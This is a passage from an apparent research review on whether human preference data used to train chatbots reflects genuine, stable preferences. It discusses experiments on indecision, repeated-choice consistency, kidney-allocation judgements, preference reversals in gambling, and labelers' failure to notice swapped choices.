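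The rest of the gap may come mainly from indecisive people. A questionnaire asked participants how hard they found decisions in general. Under forced choice, 47% of the most indecisive third were fully consistent, compared with 70% of the most decisive third. When people could defer, the figures were 78% and 72%. Part of the indecisive third's improvement must again come from making fewer choices, since people who deferred had higher indecisiveness scores. Practice also helped the forced group. Ignoring everyone's first five choices cut the original gap between the forced group and the group that could defer from 14 points to 8.

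A third experiment, at the University of Alicante, is closer to preference learning because it used only pairs. Participants judged all 15 pairs of six lotteries, and the researchers found no significant overall difference in consistency between people who had to choose and people who could defer. Forcing people to choose may well make them contradict themselves more, but the effect seems small for simple pairs.

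### Ties, indecision and a taste for coin tosses

In the headset experiments, a person who didn't mind which headset they got and a person who couldn't decide might both have clicked the same button. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes the two cases by letting people choose several options. His 273 participants went through 50 menus of gift cards and ticked as many cards as they liked on each. When one menu was selected for payment, they picked a single card from it and lost part of their cash if they had not ticked that card earlier. If they had ticked every card on that menu, the experimenter picked one at random instead. One group could also pay a small fee to avoid choosing.

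Someone who is indifferent between two options will tick both or neither in every menu. An undecided person may drop only one of them when a better option is added to the menu, as in the career example, or may pay to avoid the choice.

Gerasimou compared each person's choices with three rules, one based on complete preferences and two on incomplete ones. Allowing for about five stray answers in 50, the rule based on complete preferences best matched 34% of participants, and one of the other two best matched 22%. For nearly two-thirds of that 22%, ties and indecision showed up as separate patterns, so choices alone can sometimes separate "equal" from "I cannot say". The remaining 44% did not fit any of the rules this closely, so the experiment gives no clear estimate of how many people have incomplete preferences. As with the headsets, people who could decline were more consistent.

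In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) asked participants to choose between two urns of red and black balls. Participants won €15 if a ball of their colour came out. The mix in the second urn was unknown and stayed the same, while the first urn's chance of winning changed in steps of 5 percentage points, from 0 to 100%, over 21 questions. Participants could instead say "I am indifferent between the two urns" and leave the choice to a fair random device. A person with a definite view should want this option at most once.

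Someone who values the unknown urn like a 40% chance of winning should be indifferent only when the known urn offers 40%, but someone who can say only that the unknown urn's chance lies between 30% and 50% may be unable to choose in five of the questions. About half of the participants let the random device decide more than once. Hardly anyone did so when Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

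It is harder to rule out that people choose a random device because they like randomising. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, Cettolin and Riedl asked, in the version of their paper published in 2019, whether people would pay a small amount to use the device. Of those who had used it repeatedly, half were never willing to pay and about a third always were. Those who were always willing seem to have wanted the randomisation for its own sake, while those who never were are more plausibly undecided.

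These results are hard to reconcile with Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that indecision was about as common when people knew the probabilities as when they didn't. Differences between the tasks might explain the discrepancy. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants had to weigh two payoffs against two others, whereas both of Cettolin and Riedl's urns offered the same prize. The buttons also had different labels, "I don't know" in one study and "I am indifferent" in the other.

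*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) tested more directly whether people like to randomise. Its 900 participants could blend two gambles, for instance by taking one with a 70% chance and the other with a 30% chance. Later they were offered one of the original gambles and their own blend, and could again mix the two. Someone who made the blend because they preferred it to either gamble should now choose it with a 100% chance. If they chose 70% because they had a wavering preference for the first gamble, they should lean towards that gamble again.

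Between 75% and 80% of the real blends fitted the wavering pattern, and fewer than 15% fitted a taste for blending. So people who randomise may often have a preference that varies from moment to moment, and counting them all as undecided would be a mistake. Participants could also skip a question and accept an undisclosed substitute, which they did in 10% to 15% of cases.

Halevy and colleagues tried to identify the cases that neither indifference nor a taste for mixing could explain. They showed 218 students two shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone wants the money, so the only difficulty is judging the sizes. Students could bet on one shape or mix the bets in any proportion. For each shape, they also stated the chance of winning that would make an ordinary lottery as good as the bet, as either a single number or a range.

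Students mixed their bets in 63% of rounds. Some were indifferent and valued each bet like a 50% chance. Others may have been hedging, since an even mix wins half the time whichever shape is larger. Halevy and colleagues prove that, in the usual models of hedging, the upper ends of the two ranges cannot add up to more than 100%. But in rounds where students gave a range, the upper ends added up to 126% on average.

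They then allowed for a much broader family of complete preferences. Even this family cannot account for someone who gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes. For any preference in the family, the upper ends u and v must satisfy

½ × ((u + v)/2 + ½) ≥ the smaller of u and v.

If both are 55%, the left side is 52.5%, which is too low. Of the rounds in which students mixed their bets, 32% were consistent with indifference, 38% with hedging, and 30% with neither. Halevy and colleagues attribute that 30% to incomplete preferences. They assume that students considered each question separately and that any complete preferences students had belonged to this broad family.

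One comparison within the experiment suggests that indecision can come from having to weigh two dimensions at once. Students saw a pair of squares and a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas as the squares. They were about equally bad at finding the larger shape, with 58% right for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. Yet they valued both bets at exactly 50% in half of the rounds with squares and only 18% of the rounds with rectangles. They gave a range in 32% of rounds with squares and 54% with rectangles. Squares differ only in side length, but one rectangle can be wider while the other is taller. This second dimension seems to have led many students to give a range instead of valuing the bets equally.

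### From simple gambles to harder choices

All of these experiments used money or small goods that participants would keep. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh and colleagues (2021) instead asked people online which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and let some of them answer that they were undecided. They argue that people are especially likely to be indecisive when a decision has moral consequences. But the answers had no effect on real patients, so participants could also have said they were undecided to avoid an unpleasant question.

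Rates from different experiments are hard to compare because paying a fee, tossing a coin and pressing "I don't know" measure different things. Changes within one experiment, such as Nielsen and Rigotti's scrambled payoffs and Halevy and colleagues' rectangles, are better evidence that the task matters. In both cases, many more people had trouble answering when the comparison became harder. Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choice captures people's tastes fairly well in simple comparisons, but they expect more indecision when options have several dimensions. Chatbot replies have several dimensions, so I expect labelers to be undecided in more than 3% of comparisons, though we can't estimate how much more from experiments with gambles and headsets.

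## Whether the same person gives the same answer twice

A labeler who can't decide between two responses but has to pick one may well pick the other next time. Preference data rarely show this, because labelers usually see each pair only once. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants reversed 14% of their strict preferences, but the answer buttons had changed between the two rounds of questions. To find out how often people contradict themselves, researchers have to repeat the question in the same form.

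### Two measures of consistency

Response stability is how often a person gives their more frequent answer when shown the same comparison repeatedly. Someone who picks the same option eight times in ten is 80% stable, whichever option it is. Test-retest agreement is the share of comparisons that a person answers the same way on two occasions.

The same behaviour usually produces a higher figure for stability than for agreement. Suppose someone picks A with probability p each time, independently of earlier answers. Two answers match if both are A or both are B, which happens with probability

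p² + (1 − p)².

If p is 86%, the chance that the two answers match is 0.74 + 0.02, or about 76%. So a person who departs from their usual answer one time in seven contradicts themselves about one time in four, because either of the two answers can be the one that departs.

This calculation assumes that p is the same for every comparison. If people instead always gave the same answer to 72% of the comparisons and tossed a coin for the other 28%, their average stability and their agreement would both be 86%. An average stability of 86% is therefore compatible with agreement anywhere from 76% to 86%.

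Stability is also biased upwards when there are few repeats, because it can never fall below 50%. Someone who answers by tossing a coin looks, on average, 75% stable after two presentations, 66% after six and 59% after twenty. The bias is small for people with a clear leaning. After six presentations, someone who picks A 80% of the time looks about 81% stable on average. Test-retest agreement doesn't have this bias, since a coin-tosser agrees with themselves half the time on average.

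### Repeated gambles

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone pointed out that people who compare the same two lights more than once do not always call the same one brighter. The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychologist Philip Nogee applied this idea to gambles in an experiment published in 1951. As Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen repeatedly accepted or refused gambles on poker dice, with a possible loss of 5 cents and possible wins from 2.5 cents to about $5. One student was so erratic that Mosteller and Nogee could not work out a utility curve for him.

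Mosteller and Nogee counted a person as indifferent if he accepted a gamble half the time, but Thornley points out that people may also pick arbitrarily between options they find incomparable.

Orme and Hey (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, asked people to choose between the gambles in each of 100 pairs on two occasions. Wilcox, in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, lists their study among many in which people often changed their choice when shown the same pair again, sometimes within a few minutes. People's tastes are unlikely to have changed that quickly, so much of this switching is probably error or wavering.

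### Who should get the kidney?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. The larger of their two studies had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs per session. Six of these pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the patients' features to make pairs harder to recognise. They analysed the 52 people who gave at least 300 answers.

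They had designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. Here is one of each.

| | Easy pair: A | Easy pair: B | Controversial pair: A | Controversial pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |
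| Share of all answers | 99.2% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

Average stability was 99.0% on this easy pair and 86.4% on this controversial one. It was similar on the other pairs, at 99.4% and 99.6% for the easy ones and 85.8% and 87.9% for the controversial ones. Given how much participants varied, the stability on controversial pairs corresponds to test-retest agreement of about 80%. In both pairs shown here, the patients differ in all five features, so the number of differences cannot explain why answers to the controversial pair were less stable. In the easy pair, nearly every feature favours patient A, while in the controversial pair people have to weigh ten years of life against a dependent and a longer wait.

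Stability also helps to explain the almost even split on the controversial pair. If everyone had chosen at random, measured stability would have been about 59%. It was 86%, so most participants must have had a fairly steady leaning, some towards one patient and some towards the other.

People varied a great deal in how stable their answers were. On each controversial pair, at least 15 people always gave the same answer, while three or four were less than 60% stable. Only five of the 52 people never changed their answer on any of the six pairs.

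Haste does not seem to explain why people answer inconsistently. On the controversial pair in the table, people averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. They also had to confirm every choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time, so misclicks probably explain little of the inconsistency.

Boerstler and colleagues suspected that people waver when a decision is close. They used each participant's answers to estimate how much weight that participant gave each feature, then calculated a score for each patient. Participants' answers to controversial pairs were less stable when the two patients had similar scores, as expected from models in which error grows as options get closer. But this result is partly circular, because the estimates included the answers to the repeated pairs. Splitting answers evenly on a pair would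 itself have pulled the two patients' scores together.

A larger study avoided this circularity by estimating the weights only from unrepeated pairs, and still found that answers were less stable when the scores were close. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,410 people for up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three. Again, six pairs came up twice per session. In two of these pairs, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In the other four, the features were split evenly, two against two or four against four.

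Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on the balanced pairs. By the formula above, 20% corresponds to test-retest agreement of 68%, or somewhat more if people differ in how much they waver. The true rates of departure may be higher, because the analysis excludes people who dropped out or failed attention checks, and they were probably less careful. On the other hand, doctors might be more consistent than the participants, who in both studies were laypeople whose answers affected no real patients.

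### Error or a change of mind?

Suppose a labeler compares A and B ten times, picking A the first six times and B the next four. Averaging the answers ranks A above B, which is right if the last four answers were errors but wrong if the labeler changed their mind. Keswani and colleagues argue that a developer should follow legitimate changes of view but ignore changes caused by tiredness or lapses of attention. The remedies they discuss include giving more weight to recent answers and treating inconsistent answers as noise. Either could make the inferred preference less accurate if the developer misjudges why the answers changed.

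Economists draw a related distinction between models in which people have one fixed preference but make errors and models in which the preference itself varies from one decision to the next (Braga, *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*). Neither kind of model involves a lasting change of mind, because a preference that varies at random can change back.

Response stability does not depend on the order of the answers, so it cannot be used to tell a lasting change from random variation. Five As followed by five Bs are 50% stable, and so are ten answers that alternate between A and B. The time between answers is more informative. If people only make random errors, they should agree with themselves as often after a week as after an hour, but if they change their minds, agreement should fall over time. Both kidney studies collected the data needed for this test, since each repeated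 pair appeared twice within a session as well as in different sessions.

Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session, then compared the predictions of each participant's models on 10,000 random pairs. Predictions agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak, at −0.12. People who completed all five sessions took a little over eight days on average, which leaves little time for a considered change of view, so changes could be larger over months.

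Two sessions with the same person can produce different models even if the person's views have not changed. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, models from different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. When the researchers repeated the exercise with simulated participants who followed a fixed rule without error, agreement rose only to 89%. More than half of the disagreement could therefore arise because the models had only 60 answers per session to learn from. Random errors by real participants would account for some of the rest.

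The same study found that models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only about 6 percentage points less than models of one person in different sessions. The true difference is probably larger, because the models compared between people each used all of a person's sessions, while those compared within one person each used a single session, and models are more accurate with more data.

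Keswani and colleagues also grouped participants by how stable their answers and their models were. The 147 people who were stable on both counts relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have grown tired and looked for a shortcut. The 153 people who were unstable on both counts used many features, and their estimated weights changed considerably from session to session. Keswani and colleagues suggest that some of these people had not yet formed a preference, while others may have preferred to consider each case afresh. Noisy answers could also explain the pattern, since they make the estimated weights change even if the person's priorities stay the same.

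Unstable participants were also harder to predict. Models trained on one person's answers each had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 unstable people than for the 147 stable ones. For a single model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Some of this extra error is unavoidable, because if somebody departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, even a model that always predicts their usual answer will be wrong 20% of the time.

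The best evidence of lasting change is that predictions for the unstable group became less accurate over time. Models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors the later a question came, and the trend for the second session narrowly missed statistical significance. Constant random error would not produce this pattern. But a lasting change does not necessarily mean that people reconsidered their views. In several gambling experiments, people chose the safer option more often as they repeated the task, and Wilcox thinks this was probably because their choices became less random, not because their attitude to risk had changed.

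These results suggest that most reversals over a week or two are error or wavering, and that a smaller share are lasting changes in some people. Reversals are concentrated in close decisions and can occur within minutes, and consistency declines only weakly over time. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show why somebody changed an answer, and recommend also collecting people's reasons. Reasons are limited evidence too, because participants with the most stable answers tended to rate more features as important than they seemed to use. This difference between groups was barely significant, however, and did not appear when people ranked the features.

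### Retesting judgements of chatbot responses

A retest from October 2026 is closer to what labelers do. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one response came from a model that had information about the user, such as habits and recent activities, and the other came from the same model without it. People could rate either response "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two "about the same".

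Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. The researchers counted how often people preferred the same response both times, even if the strength of the preference had changed.

| First answer | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

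The overall rate is lower than the about 80% on the controversial kidney pairs, but 75 comparisons are too few to measure it precisely. Treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 78%. The uncertainty is greater than this interval suggests, because the comparisons came from only ten people, and one or two erratic participants could have lowered the rate considerably.

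The difference between strong and slight preferences is even less certain. If both were equally repeatable, a difference of 15 points or more would turn up by chance about one time in six. Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, since the kidney studies found more reversals in close decisions, but this retest adds little evidence for that. For slight preferences alone, the confidence interval runs from 41% to 74%, so people may have been no more consistent than chance, or about as consistent as the full group.

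Two features of the design could have lowered agreement. Someone who moved from "slightly better" to "about the same" would count as disagreeing, although their view had barely changed. Some questions concerned short-term needs, such as when to prepare a presentation due the next day, and people may judge a response differently once the deadline has passed. However, the researchers had selected pairs in which the information about the user made a substantial difference, which probably raised agreement, since ordinary pairs of responses might be harder to tell apart.

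*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its reward model only on strong preferences, because slight ones seemed unreliable. The model predicted 72.8% of these correctly for people it had not trained on, which the paper describes as approaching the retest rate of 73.9%. But a model may be able to beat the retest rate, because a retest compares two answers that may each be wrong, while a prediction only has to match one. If people gave their usual answer with the same probability on every strong preference, a retest rate of 73.9% would imply a probability of about 85%, and a perfect model would be right that often. The limit would be 73.9% only if every preference were either completely firm or a coin toss.

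Leaving out slight preferences makes the remaining answers more repeatable, but it discards useful data. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close decisions reveal the most about where a person's choice switches from one option to the other. Nearly everyone prefers the patient who gains 15 more years of life, has two dependents and has waited longer. To learn how many years of life a person would trade for a dependent, a researcher needs answers to the pairs on which that person is most likely to waver.

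## Preferences formed while answering

Someone who wavers over which patient should get a kidney may still have a view about how much having a dependent matters compared with extra years of life. Someone else may never have thought about it and will answer anyway. Social scientists describe two kinds of answer that can result. A non-attitude is an answer from a person who holds no view on the question, so it contains no information about what they prefer. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. The person does then hold a view, but it did not exist before the question, and another way of asking might have produced a different one.

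### Answers from people with no opinion

The idea of non-attitudes comes from political surveys. In the late 1950s, researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that, on a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later. If people had answered by tossing a coin, 10 in 20 would have done so. He estimated that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept their positions.

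Converse found that people's first answers predicted their third answers, four years later, as well as their second answers did. If people had been making lasting changes of mind, agreement would have fallen over time. He proposed that some people have a firm opinion and never change it, while everyone else answers at random. This fitted the data almost perfectly for a question about the roles of government and private companies in areas like housing and electrical power. It fitted other questions less well, and he suspected that a small third group had really changed their minds on those.

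If a share s of the public has a firm opinion and the rest toss a coin, a person's two answers match with probability s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 30%, so 70% of the public would have no opinion on a typical question.

A less drastic account also gives the 65% figure. Suppose half the public leans each way and everyone gives their usual answer about 77% of the time. Two answers from the same person then match 65% of the time, however far apart in time they are. A third round of questions would not separate the two accounts, because under both, 47.5% of people take the same side all three times. They first differ in the fourth round, when 39% of people would have taken the same side every time under the earlier account and 36% under this one.

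Converse had other evidence that people differ in this respect. He found that people who had brought up an issue themselves during an interview gave much more stable answers on it, almost as stable as loyalty to a political party. So badly written questions cannot explain all the instability. But the people who did not bring up the issue may have had weak opinions rather than none.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

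The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), quotes a joke in which a baseball umpire says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks that people likewise often have no preference until they are asked for one, especially when the options are complex and unfamiliar.

His main evidence is the preference reversal, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic demonstrated in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). They later repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where one pair of bets looked like this:

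| | Chance of winning | Win | Chance of losing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 1 in 12 | 24 chips |
| Risky bet | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 10 in 12 | 5 chips |

Both bets paid 9 chips on average, and each chip was worth 25 cents. Participants chose each bet about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and about 88% asked more for the risky one. Among people who had chosen the safe bet, 87% still asked more for the risky one.

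Random error around a fixed preference cannot explain this. If it could, most people who chose the safe bet would also have put a higher price on it. Instead, people's choices barely predicted their prices. The figures imply that about 89% of those who chose the risky bet priced it higher, and those who chose the safe bet priced the risky bet higher about as often.

People whose preferences reverse between choosing and pricing can still be consistent within each task. In an interview transcript, Lichtenstein questions a student who had chosen a safe bet over a risky one all three times. Yet the student always priced the risky bet higher, at 500, 650 and 550 points, against 400 each time for the safe one. Repeating only the choices would have shown a completely stable preference. Repeating a question in the same form therefore cannot reveal whether a preference depends on that form.

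Suppose a student prefers a safe bet to a risky one but values the safe bet at 9 chips and the risky bet at 12. These answers cannot all reflect one ranking. If he starts with the risky bet, an experimenter can trade him the safe one for it, buy the safe one from him for 9 chips, and sell him back the risky one for 12. He then has the bet he started with and 3 fewer chips. According to Slovic, some people persisted in such answers and would have kept losing money without ever playing a bet.

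Economists doubted the finding. David Grether and Charles Plott, in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They worked from a list of 13 criticisms and possible flaws, including that people may behave oddly when the experimenters are psychologists. The reversals persisted even though Grether and Plott offered special incentives, allowed people to express indifference, and had economists run the sessions.

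Later researchers had more success reducing reversals with experimental markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Slovic writes that two teams, one of them James Cox and Grether, eliminated reversals this way, but Collins and James (2015) credit Cox and Grether only with reducing them. People can therefore learn to answer consistently, but labelers comparing chatbot responses don't lose money when they contradict themselves.

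Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced the reversals to their causes by adding a third option, a sum of cash between the two prices. Someone might choose the safe bet over the risky one, yet price the safe bet at 9 chips and the risky one at 12. If he would rather have 10 chips than the risky bet, he has overpriced it. Cycles among choices made up 10% of the reversals, and the other 90% arose because people weighed the bets differently when choosing and when pricing. Overpricing of the risky bet alone accounted for nearly two-thirds of all the reversals.

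Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people set a price by starting with the amount to win and adjusting it downwards for the chance of losing, so a large prize pulls the price up. Choosing has no such natural starting point. When a later experiment replaced some cash prizes with prizes such as cinema passes, which are harder to use as a starting point, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

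Choices may be biased too. Tversky, Slovic and Shmuel Sattath asked people to choose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing number so that the two programmes were equally attractive. Judging by their numbers, only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives. The researchers concluded that people give more weight to the most important attribute when they choose than when they set a trade-off.

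Pairwise comparisons of chatbot responses could have the same slant. If labelers consider accuracy more important than kindness, a reward model fitted to their choices might give more weight to accuracy than the labelers would if asked how much kindness they would give up for it. Neither choosing between responses nor stating a tradeoff is obviously the correct way to measure their preferences.

### Four types of answer

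Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply these ideas to the data that developers use to train chatbots. They sort answers into four types:

| Type | What produces the answer | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no view | Very different scores for the same item on different occasions | Discard it or give it less weight |
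| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot | Scores that change with the wording | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the text or the task | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, perhaps still unsettled | Scores that hold up over time and across wordings | Train on it |

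They propose four tests to tell the types apart: repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and comparing a person's answers to different items that concern the same value. None of these detects people who interpret the question differently from one another but consistently. If one labeler always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both would pass every test.

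Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two public datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people score chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The reply was an ordinary greeting with an offer of help.

The researchers found 44 cases in which one person scored identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They classed the greeting as a non-attitude because they could not think of any preference that would explain the scores. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one person scored 87 and 54, counted as a constructed preference because it could seem either balanced or evasive. Another person gave 47 and then 1 to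 a reply that only repeated the user's words, and the researchers concluded that this person had probably not read it the first time.

The proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers classified only inconsistent answers. They also chose each answer's type partly by its topic, so their finding that all the inconsistent scores for greetings and thanks were non-attitudes follows largely from how they classified them.

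These are also scores rather than choices. Someone who finds a greeting acceptable still has to decide whether "acceptable" means 50 or 100, and may decide differently next time, even though they might always choose that greeting over a rude one. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem, but a labeler who has to pick between two polite greetings may have no preference to report.

### Which differences are inconsistent?

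Ghafouri and colleagues report higher overall rates of inconsistency than their data justify. In PRISM, they counted 136 of 683 pairs as inconsistent, but the two replies were identical in only 65 of those 136. In the other 71, the replies differed, so giving them different scores was not inconsistent.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's scores for how harmful it would be to answer various requests. The researchers compared seven pairs of similar requests and found scores at least 15 points apart in 240 of 673 cases. But in four of the seven pairs, they expected people to score the two requests differently. In one of these, the first request is about how a school records grades, and the other is about what personal details it keeps on its pupils. About 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they expected.

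The three pairs that they considered equivalent are better evidence. People's scores on these pairs differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. In one pair, both versions asked how to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous power levels, but in different technical terms. One person scored the first version 100 and the second 0.

Nobody in PluriHarms scored the same wording twice, however, so some of these differences could have appeared without any rewording. Averages help separate random error from the effect of wording, since random error should largely cancel out across 90 or 100 people. For two of the pairs, the average scores were within about a point of each other. For the reactor requests, they were 80 and 65, so the wording probably mattered. But people may have seen a real difference between those requests, since only the first mentions ignoring alarms, and a single researcher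 decided which pairs were equivalent.

### Do inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by how much that person's scores varied across random groups of requests. The measure does not use repeated items.

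Requests on the same theme can differ greatly in severity. A person who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a request for help with stalking 90 would look inconsistent on this measure, while someone who rates every privacy question 80 would look consistent.

The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency makes the pooled judgement more lenient. But strict raters also have less room to vary, because their scores are closer to the top of the scale. Dividing by a person's overall variation only partly corrects for this.

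For example, suppose a lenient rater scores three requests on one theme at 40, 60 and 80, and three unrelated requests at 0, 10 and 20. A stricter rater ranks them in the same order but adds 40 points to each score, up to the maximum of 100. The stricter rater's scores for the theme are then 80, 100 and 100, and the measure of inconsistency is 0.20, compared with 0.42 for the lenient rater. The stricter rater therefore looks twice as consistent, although neither rater has contradicted themselves.

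Simulated panels of five raters gave the verdicts, with a score of 50 as the dividing line. Using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two. Removing the less consistent half alone would change about 11% of verdicts.

Dropping half the raters at random would also change some borderline verdicts, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report how many. Their result is good evidence that strict and lenient raters reach different verdicts, but it does little to show that the lenient raters had no real opinions.

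### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is that people were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and depends on the wording and the type of content. But attention checks can miss an occasional lapse, and the researchers themselves attribute some of the 44 cases to the person not having read the reply.

Another objection is that errors average out over many answers, or that a better statistical model could give each person a separate error rate. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that averaging does not remove errors that mostly go in one direction, and that an error rate cannot distinguish a meaningless answer from one that stays informative as long as the wording does not change. Preference reversals support this reply better than the harm scores do, because the casino participants' prices nearly all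 favoured the same bet.

They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a task with 10,000 answers would add $250 to a budget of $5,000, so cost is less of an obstacle than it may seem. They also respond to the suggestion that human preferences will matter less as developers adopt other training methods, arguing that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on these preferences.

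They concede that nobody knows how common these problems are in practice, or whether removing inconsistent answers would improve reward models. They also accept that labelers probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are concerned with harder judgements, such as whether a response is politically neutral.

### When a labeler's choice is swapped

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people would notice if a researcher secretly reversed their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After half of the choices, they saw a single response on a new page, described as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why it was better. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected.

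Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen a response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

It doesn't follow that the original choices were arbitrary. A participant could have chosen for a good reason and then forgotten which text was which, since the two responses were no longer side by side. Some may have noticed the swap and said nothing. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said the response was not their choice, but nine people who never objected later described the swap in a questionnaire.

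The explanations suggest that people had reasons for many of their choices. Of the 200 explanations, 69 matched the content of the response that the person had originally chosen, and 42 matched the one on the screen. The rest either identified the swap or were too vague to classify. So 62% of the explanations that matched one response matched the original choice, which participants could no longer see.

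Many of the choices were probably close. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, not much better than chance. But firm preferences that differ between people would also produce disagreement. To find out whether the choices were arbitrary, a researcher would have to show the same people the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future work.

The swaps also came after the computer had recorded each choice, and ordinary labelling has no equivalent step that would put the wrong answer into the data. Wu separately tested how deliberately reversed labels affect reward models, but the experiment on people does not show how many labels are wrong to begin with.

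It does show that people's explanations can be unreliable. Keswani and colleagues recommended collecting reasons to find out why answers change, but about one explanation in five here defended a response the person had rejected. Believing that one made a choice can also affect later preferences. Wu cites experiments in which people who accepted a swapped photograph of a face carried the reversed preference into later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote.

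### Using constructed preferences

A preference that someone forms on the spot can still reflect what they care about. In one experiment that Slovic describes, people adjusted pairs of options, such as two baseball players with different batting averages and home run totals, until both seemed equally good. In a later session, they chose between the options they had matched, and tended to pick the one that was better on the more important attribute. Their choices contained information about their priorities, even though they had judged the options equal.

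Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of this defence. They regard choosing A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on. In the Bradley-Terry model, it corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1.

This works only if the contexts vary. Suppose a labeler picks the more accurate response whenever the question brings accuracy to mind first, and otherwise picks the kinder one. If three-quarters of the possible wordings bring accuracy to mind first, a developer who uses all the wordings equally often will record the more accurate response as the winner 75% of the time. If the developer always uses a single wording that brings accuracy to mind first, that response will win every time, and the fitted reward gap between the two responses will grow without limit. Repeating the same question would make this worse, but rewording it would reveal that the labeler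 also cares about kindness.

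## Whether a person's choices fit a single order

A labeler who focuses on accuracy in one comparison and kindness in the next may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. But people also make mistakes, so a single cycle is weak evidence that a person's preferences don't fit a single order.

Suppose somebody ranks three options A, B, C, and picks the lower-ranked option by accident with probability e in each comparison. The three answers form a cycle if the person gets only A against C wrong, or gets only that pair right. The chance of this is

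e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

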